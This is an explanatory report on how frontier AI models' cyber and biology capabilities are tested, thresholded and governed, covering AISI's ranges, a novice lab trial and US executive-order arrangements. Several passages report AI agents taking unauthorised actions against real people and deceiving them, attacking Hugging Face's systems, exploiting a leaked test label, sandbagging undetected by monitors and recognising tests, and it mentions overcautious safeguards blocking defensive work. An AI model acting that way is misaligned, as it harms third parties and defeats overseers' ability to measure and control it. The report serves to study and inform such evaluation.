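AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulated network, "Zero Energy", belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Zero Energy has stronger controls than "The Last Ones", including automated protection on its machines, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

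AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had already solved Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At similar prices, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows when it measures time horizons would cost only about $6.

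A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended. It gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach themselves, although they still had no login details. The result therefore does not show that they could have broken in from outside. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error cannot explain why the newer models did so much better. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

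Zero Energy still had no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. But the network had no real users and none of the neglected old systems that often give attackers a way in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the network may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

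Evading defenders is a separate skill, and other tests suggest that models are worse at it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the same model averaged 100% on individual challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion it averaged 52%, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That may be compatible with AISI's result, since the setup error weakened Zero Energy's defences and nobody was watching the network.

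OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). Stricter safeguards affect who can use the capability, but not AISI's measurement of it. AISI tested the models working alone, so it did not measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker. A skilled attacker working with a model might achieve more than the model did alone.

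### Questions, experts and plans in biology and chemistry

Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot safely let it try to make a biological or chemical weapon. For these weapons they use substitute tests, which vary in cost and in how closely they resemble the harmful task. People who test models for nuclear risks face the same problem and also need security clearances.

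Question sets are the cheapest option, and testers can give the same questions to every new model. To obtain a baseline, AISI had people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience answer its questions. AISI reported that they scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and that frontier models had far surpassed the biology baseline and were quickly catching up in chemistry. The experts probably scored low because these subjects are so specialised that few people know every part of their field.

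In *expert red-teaming*, specialists question a model freely and judge how useful its answers would be to someone trying to cause harm. They can follow up on a vague answer and notice problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. But the results depend heavily on who the experts are. The three chemists who examined Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed widely about how much it could help such a person.

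*Planning tasks* ask a model to write a laboratory procedure or work out why an experiment failed. Experts can mark the answers against a guide that lists what a good plan must contain. AISI reports that models improved considerably at both kinds of task over two years. These tests resemble laboratory work more closely than a quiz does, but someone who has never worked in a laboratory can still fail to carry out a good plan.

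### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of how much AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A computer program randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better because its members were more able to begin with.

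The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that is not known to cause disease. They gave participants safety training and goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

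Participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on.

The researchers chose their main measure of success before the trial began. It was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Uplift, as defined earlier, was therefore −1.4 percentage points, a difference of about one person that could easily be due to chance.

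Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people get started and make progress, though few reached the end.

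Because so few people finished, the researchers added a *post-hoc* analysis (one they had not planned in advance) that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could do a task with the internet alone, a factor of 1.4 would raise that to 28%. The interval includes 1, so the models may not have helped, but it stops below 3, so a tripling of success looks unlikely for these models and these participants.

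Models that do so well on biology questions may have helped so little partly because experts write those questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers, which participants could not easily check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. The participants also did their own elicitation after only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

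The trial may underestimate what a determined novice could do now. The newest model it used dates from August 2025, and later models may give better advice. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. The researchers chose its size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants received a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

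The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They registered their main measure before the trial and fixed their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Those steps reduce the risk that funders or researchers would choose the most convenient result afterwards.

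### Comparing released models

CAISI also tests publicly available models, especially Chinese ones. According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, comparing three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on performance, cost and security.

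A more recent comparison is the joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release, and updated in August. The testers used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model earns credit as it moves from triggering a crash towards taking full control. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber a month earlier, scored 24%.

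Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about five months earlier. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 runs.

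The testers also put the models on a common scale, using a method inspired by *item response theory*, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different tests. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. For example, if the weaker model has a 1 in 11 chance (odds of 1 to 10), the stronger one has an even chance. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because hosting problems limited which tests the testers could run, so they based it on ExploitBench alone.

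CAISI often expresses such results as a gap in time. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. AISI found that the open-weight model it assessed was 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. These gaps are between public releases, and a company may have a stronger model that it has not released.

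Not all of CAISI's findings favour American companies, though readers abroad may suspect it of bias towards them. In 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, using nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also found the model more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably not have drawn attention to that result if it only wanted to promote American models.

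More seriously, readers may mistake these comparisons for a ranking of danger. The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary user of the public versions might therefore get more help with an attack from Kimi K3 than from the American models, even though Kimi K3 is less capable. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

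A model may also remember the answers to a public benchmark instead of working them out, if its training data included details of the flaws or their repairs. ExploitBench is public and uses known flaws, so this could have affected some of its scores. Testers can reduce the risk by keeping their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check the questions.

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tackles this problem. Participation is voluntary (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model, and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so the data is less likely to end up in a model's training. The *AITE Overview* says that NIST will post the results of every submitted system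 with the name of the organisation that submitted it.

AITE does not yet test for national security risks. Its first three tasks are interpreting images used to control quantum devices, checking variations in human genomes and recognising public safety emergencies. It is run by a part of NIST other than CAISI. The same arrangement could still be useful for security tests, because an organisation such as a power company could find out how models perform on its private data without publishing that data.

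### When a test causes harm

Realistic tests can harm people who have nothing to do with them. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber evaluation took unauthorised actions against real people on the live internet. Some of the agents tried to deceive these people, although AISI had never told the agents to do so. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Other organisations have reported similar incidents during their own tests.

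AISI deliberately made the tasks difficult, and configuration mistakes sometimes led agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. AISI suspected that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

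AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs tasks, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most testing. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access.

Testers can also simulate everything outside the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which other language models simulated the computer systems, so none of GPT-6 Astra's actions could reach the real world. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Simulation makes it safer to study what a model tends to do, but it is less suitable for measuring capability, because the simulating model may report that an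 attack worked when it would have failed on a real computer.

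## What a test result does and does not show

When a model passes a capability evaluation, it has done one task in one setting. To conclude that the model is dangerous, an official must also believe that it would succeed under real conditions, that it gives people more help than they could get by other means, that people who want to cause harm can use it, and that existing defences would not stop them. Each belief needs its own evidence, and tests of the model supply only some of it.

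### From a pass to a danger

Even a pass needs checking, because a model can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, it was given the description of a 2023 flaw and its fix, but failed to exploit that flaw. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company suspected memory had inflated the score, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported before, which memory is unlikely to explain.

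Testers can also reveal part of the answer by accident. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model used a label in the test environment containing the phrase "single_true" to infer that exactly one would. With that hint, a model could guess correctly a fifth of the time. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts, and a tester who looked only at scores would have missed it.

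The next step is to infer from the test what a model could do in real conditions. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser through previously unknown flaws. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They told Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The second result is much better evidence of what Astra could do in real conditions, but it still comes from a laboratory, where the browser opened the file that Astra had prepared. A real attacker would have to get a victim to open the file without alerting anyone. Tests on current, fully protected software, preferably with people defending it, provide evidence for this step.

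The browser test also provides little evidence about uplift, because the experts could not give Astra any ideas. A spy agency with its own exploit writers might save some time and money by using Astra, while a criminal gang without them might gain a new ability. Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial, like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in the laboratory, or at least a comparison with what skilled people and rival models can do for the same money.

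The result of that comparison depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, measures a model's help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline included every current model, each developer could say that its new model added almost nothing to what its rivals' models already offered, and all of them could be right while the danger grew. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it overstates what would change if one company withdrew its model.

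Availability depends on safeguards, accounts and security against theft. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, which Anthropic released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying model therefore measures the capability of both, but Fable users can get much less help with those tasks than Mythos users. To find out how much less, testers try *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Intelligence agencies and developers monitoring their own models have to find out whether anyone with bad intentions is trying to get round the safeguards.

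Evidence about the last step, how much harm occurs after defences are in place, comes almost entirely from outside AI companies. OpenAI reported Astra's findings to the makers of the affected software. The exploits lose most of their value once users have installed the patches, but no test of Astra can measure how long that will take.

Each step adds uncertainty. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵). That is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but a weaker reason to relax, because there are many possible attackers and targets, and serious harm may need only one case in which every step holds.

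### What a failure shows

A model may fail a test only because the testers stopped too soon. Astra's browser attack took 29 hours to succeed the first time, with up to 64 subagents (helper agents working for the main one), so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. Results from longer tests also go out of date, because people keep finding better tools and prompts for existing models. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

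Testers who claim that a model *cannot* do something therefore have to show how hard they tried to make it succeed. Their claim is stronger if several scaffolds fail, if performance stops improving well before the budget runs out, and if retraining the model for the task makes no difference. It also helps to know where the model gets stuck. If it can finish the task after one small hint, a moderately skilled attacker could probably supply that hint.

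Test results also depend on how testers score refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how in making biological weapons, with a warning level of 80%, the score of an expert consensus. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.3%. It refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to another 16, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. If OpenAI had left those 16 questions out, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does with refusals, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra is below the warning level under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but it means that training a model to refuse more can make the model look more dangerous.

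A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it.

### What ten runs can tell

Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three of its first ten runs, but its true success rate could be far from 30%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten runs would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be equally unusual if it were 65%.

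Ten failures out of ten also do not show that a model's success rate is close to zero. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the testers can rule out only success rates above about 26%. To rule out rates above 1%, they would need 299 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A government could easily afford that for one important question, but not for every task and every model.

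Perfect scores have the same limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over the company network in six of ten runs, and the earlier one did so in three of ten. But if the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. Most of the evidence that the later checkpoint had improved comes from other results, such as its success on the industrial network.

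All these calculations account only for random variation. Even if AISI had run Zero Energy a thousand times, the error that gave the models too much access would have remained.

### When an attacker keeps trying

Even a low success rate in a test may be enough for an attacker. Someone with a 10% chance of success per try who makes 50 independent tries has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of succeeding at least once. A tester who ran the same model only ten times would see no successes about 35% of the time.

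"Independent" here means that the result of one try does not change the odds of the next. Tries against the same target are often not independent, because they fail for the same reason. Suppose a model always breaks into one kind of network in ten and never breaks into the other nine. Its average success rate is 10%, but 50 tries against a single network, chosen without knowing its kind, still have only a 10% chance of succeeding even once. Fifty tries against 50 unrelated networks will probably succeed at least once, because some of those networks will probably be the vulnerable kind.

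Testers can distinguish these situations by reporting results for each task as well as the average. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker with plenty of time, and the second to one who expects a single chance. Neither figure is much evidence that repeated attempts would solve the tenth scenario.

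Defenders also react. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the target, which then locks the attacker out for good. Each try then has an 18% chance of ending in a lockout, so the chance of ever succeeding is 0.10 ÷ 0.28, or about 36%, instead of more than 99%. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better. Most simulated networks include neither alarms nor lockouts, so their results are better evidence about attacks on copies of a system, which an attacker can practise on in private, than about attacks on the system itself.

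### Thresholds as decisions

Because tests leave so much doubt, a threshold serves as a rule for deciding when to restrict a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. A false alarm means restricting a model that was safe enough, and a miss means releasing one that was not. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it makes sense when *p* times the harm from a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from a false alarm. For someone who considers a miss 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, that is true whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

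This gives some idea of how much testing is enough. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with that ability would succeed in a tenth of its test runs. If the first ten runs all fail, the probability drops to 8%, which is still too high to release the model under the rule above. After 20 failures it is about 3%, which is low enough. These numbers are invented, but in practice people make the same judgement with vaguer numbers.

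False alarms cause harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and even tasks that have little to do with security. If an overcautious threshold prevents a hospital's security team from using the best model to find weaknesses in its own systems, the hospital is less safe.

Developers rarely publish costs or probabilities like these. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level, and then makes an overall judgement. Some of these thresholds are little more than informed guesses. In one test, a model predicts how changes to a human protein affect the protein's function, and a perfect prediction scores 1. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that choosing it was difficult.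 Astra scored 0.40, which is below the threshold.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for cyber and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, so they correspond more closely to OpenAI's biological and chemical levels than to its cyber ones.

| | OpenAI, cyber | OpenAI, biological and chemical | Anthropic, chemical and biological |
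|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High: gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create known threats | CB-1: helps with making weapons that already exist |
| Upper level | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | CB-2: can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons |
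| Decisions in September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: Critical | GPT-6 Astra: High | Claude Mythos 5.1: below CB-2; Claude Sonnet 5.5: treated as CB-1 |

Both companies' upper biological level concerns new weapons and their lower level concerns known weapons, but differences in wording could change a result. For example, a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing any of its members might reach OpenAI's Critical level but not CB-2. A finding of "Critical" for Astra in cyber and "below CB-2" for Mythos 5.1 in biology does not show which model is more dangerous.

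On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it paused any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It made a definite finding on 1 September and released the model two days later. Acting on suspicion leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, which is sensible if a miss could be disastrous.

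The evidence for the "Critical" finding is strong but incomplete. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI described only two targets, a browser and an operating system. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI may have got better results by giving the model more time and more subagents. "Critical" goes somewhat beyond these results as a description of what Astra has done, but it is easy to defend as a decision about how carefully to handle the model.

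The consequences of the finding were less clear than the definition. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. This satisfied the framework only if the controls OpenAI introduced that month count as the safeguards it still had to specify. Setting a threshold in advance is much less useful if the company decides what crossing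 it requires only after a model has crossed it.

Anthropic has had difficulty deciding whether a model has reached the CB-2 threshold at all. In June, it judged in *Claude Fable 5* that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The definition of CB-2 had changed shortly before. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, notes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new definition requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the new definition appears harder to meet, and under it a model can give significant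 help without reaching CB-2.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the September decision on the model depended mostly on exercises in which people questioned it and judged its strategic thinking, ideas and technical advice to be inadequate. Such exercises are slow and hard to repeat, and their results depend on who takes part. For Sonnet 5.5, a less demanding case, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and reused the protections it had built for Claude Opus 5.

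### Should a threshold be secret?

Outsiders could criticise all these decisions because the companies had published their definitions. They can't do the same for the US government's threshold for covered frontier models, which is set through a classified process.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train to the test. A developer that knew the questions could teach a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, while leaving it just as useful to an attacker. Publishing a test can also distort results even if nobody cheats, as Astra's score on ExploitBench suggests. The other main argument for secrecy is that a good test may contain dangerous information. If officials tested whether a model could break into a particular make of power-station controller, attackers who saw the test would learn which equipment the government considers weak. OpenAI withheld the names of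 the browser and operating system that Astra broke into for a similar reason. Tests involving nuclear weapons almost have to be secret, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study the development of these weapons outside a classified setting.

These arguments support keeping the test questions secret, but they are weaker for the definition of the threshold, which can be public without revealing any tasks. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from OpenAI's definition of Critical. An exact cut-off score is somewhat more sensitive, since a developer could aim just below it, but it may not stay secret for long. If officials declare one model covered and leave out another with slightly lower public scores, competitors can guess roughly where the cut-off is.

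Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret definition is sensible or whether it has changed. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 attracted attention because people could compare the two versions. If the NSA moved its threshold to include or exclude a particular model, the public record might look the same. Developers would also find it harder to prepare. OpenAI could start strengthening Astra's safeguards in early August because it knew what Critical meant. A company facing a secret threshold might learn that it had crossed it only when officials told it, perhaps days before a planned release.

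A government could keep the questions classified and publish the definition, the number of runs, the computing budget and the rule for handling refusals. If the exact cut-off also had to stay secret, the government could write it in a classified document and, before testing a model, publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the document's text. Anyone who later saw the declassified document could recalculate the code and confirm that officials had not altered the cut-off after seeing the model's results. The hash would not show that the cut-off was sensible. People with security clearances who do not work for the agency, such as congressional staff or scientists from another department, would have to judge that by examining the tests and the errors they produce.

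## How governments get access to models and what they may do with the results

Anyone can test a model that is already public, so CAISI did not need Moonshot AI's permission to assess Kimi K3. Officials need the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to test a closed model before its release or with its safeguards removed. How they get access affects how much they learn and what they can do about an alarming result.

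### Four kinds of arrangement

Under a *voluntary agreement*, a developer promises to let officials test its models but can usually withdraw without penalty. Governments can also make testing a *condition of public purchase*, buying only from developers that submit their models. A developer can still refuse if it is willing to lose those sales.

A *legal duty to submit to evaluation* requires developers to give officials access to a model or face a penalty. The developer can still release the model, whatever the officials find, unless another law lets them stop it. A *licence before release* makes it illegal to release a model until officials approve it. American law requires this kind of approval for new medicines but lets carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, although the government can test the cars and order recalls.

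| | Coverage | Speed | Candour | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Developers that choose to sign | Quick to set up and change | Little reason to hide problems, but no penalty for hiding them | Officials can only advise |
| Condition of public purchase | Developers that want government contracts | Fairly quick, as contracts come up | Depends on how much the contract is worth | Loss of sales |
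| Legal duty to submit | Every developer the law defines | Slow to pass, but need not delay releases | Penalties for lying, but lawyers may limit answers to what the law requires | Fines and court orders |
| Licence before release | Every developer the law defines | Slow to pass, and every release has to wait | Strong reason to understate dangerous abilities | Officials can block a release |

The entries on candour are guesses about incentives and could be wrong for a particular company. A developer that expects to deal with the same regulator for years might be frank with it even when a launch is at stake.

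### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

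Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 to give the US government early access to their models, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed US officials, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft's agreement also covers research on unexpected model behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not one of these five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the agreements as covering every major American frontier developer.

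The agreements gave CAISI much of what a good evaluation needs, including unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, and the option of testing in classified settings. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that they also gave it help from the TRAINS Taskforce. But Transformer noted that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government was legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

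### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order has three parts (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. NIST has a consulting role in the process as a whole, but the director does not have to consult it about which models qualify. Because the process covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking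 would not qualify.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. A separate clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, which became important within days.

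Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though much of the press reported that they come before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January, 61 days before the public. If the press were right, the government would have to wait until 2 March, a day after the banks. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give the government only two days and still comply with the order.

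Earlier versions of the order would have given the government longer access to models. Trump had planned to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR says that the draft allowed access for up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. BGR describes the review window as voluntary, but The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls it mandatory testing.

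Thirty days is probably enough for most cyber tests if the tests already exist. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network took 15.4 hours, so testers could complete 46 such runs one after another in 30 days, and many more in parallel. But AISI took five months to build that network, so testers have to build their tests before a model arrives. Biology tests would need longer. The trial of novices in the laboratory ran for eight weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 30.

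The government also wanted time to prepare. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that the Pentagon would use early access to secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. A longer period gives the government more time for this work, but it delays trusted partners, who get the model only after the government does. AISI found that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. A 90-day review would use up roughly half of that lead before a bank or power company could start using the model to look for flaws in its own systems.

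### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August, but they have not published it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

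Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and employees would have limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, a company that submits a model might have to stop using it for its own research for a month. This would address a risk that the voluntary system leaves open, because a model can also cause harm inside the company that built it. It would also give companies a reason to avoid having their models designated.

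Nolan also reports that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible. Results can differ between checkpoints, so testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get. But the later the test, the less time the developer has to fix any problems, and the more the developer loses by delaying the launch.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order does not distinguish between open and closed ones. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after a bad result. The exclusion makes more sense as a judgement about who would cooperate. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which "China doesn't care about" (Axios' *What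 Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

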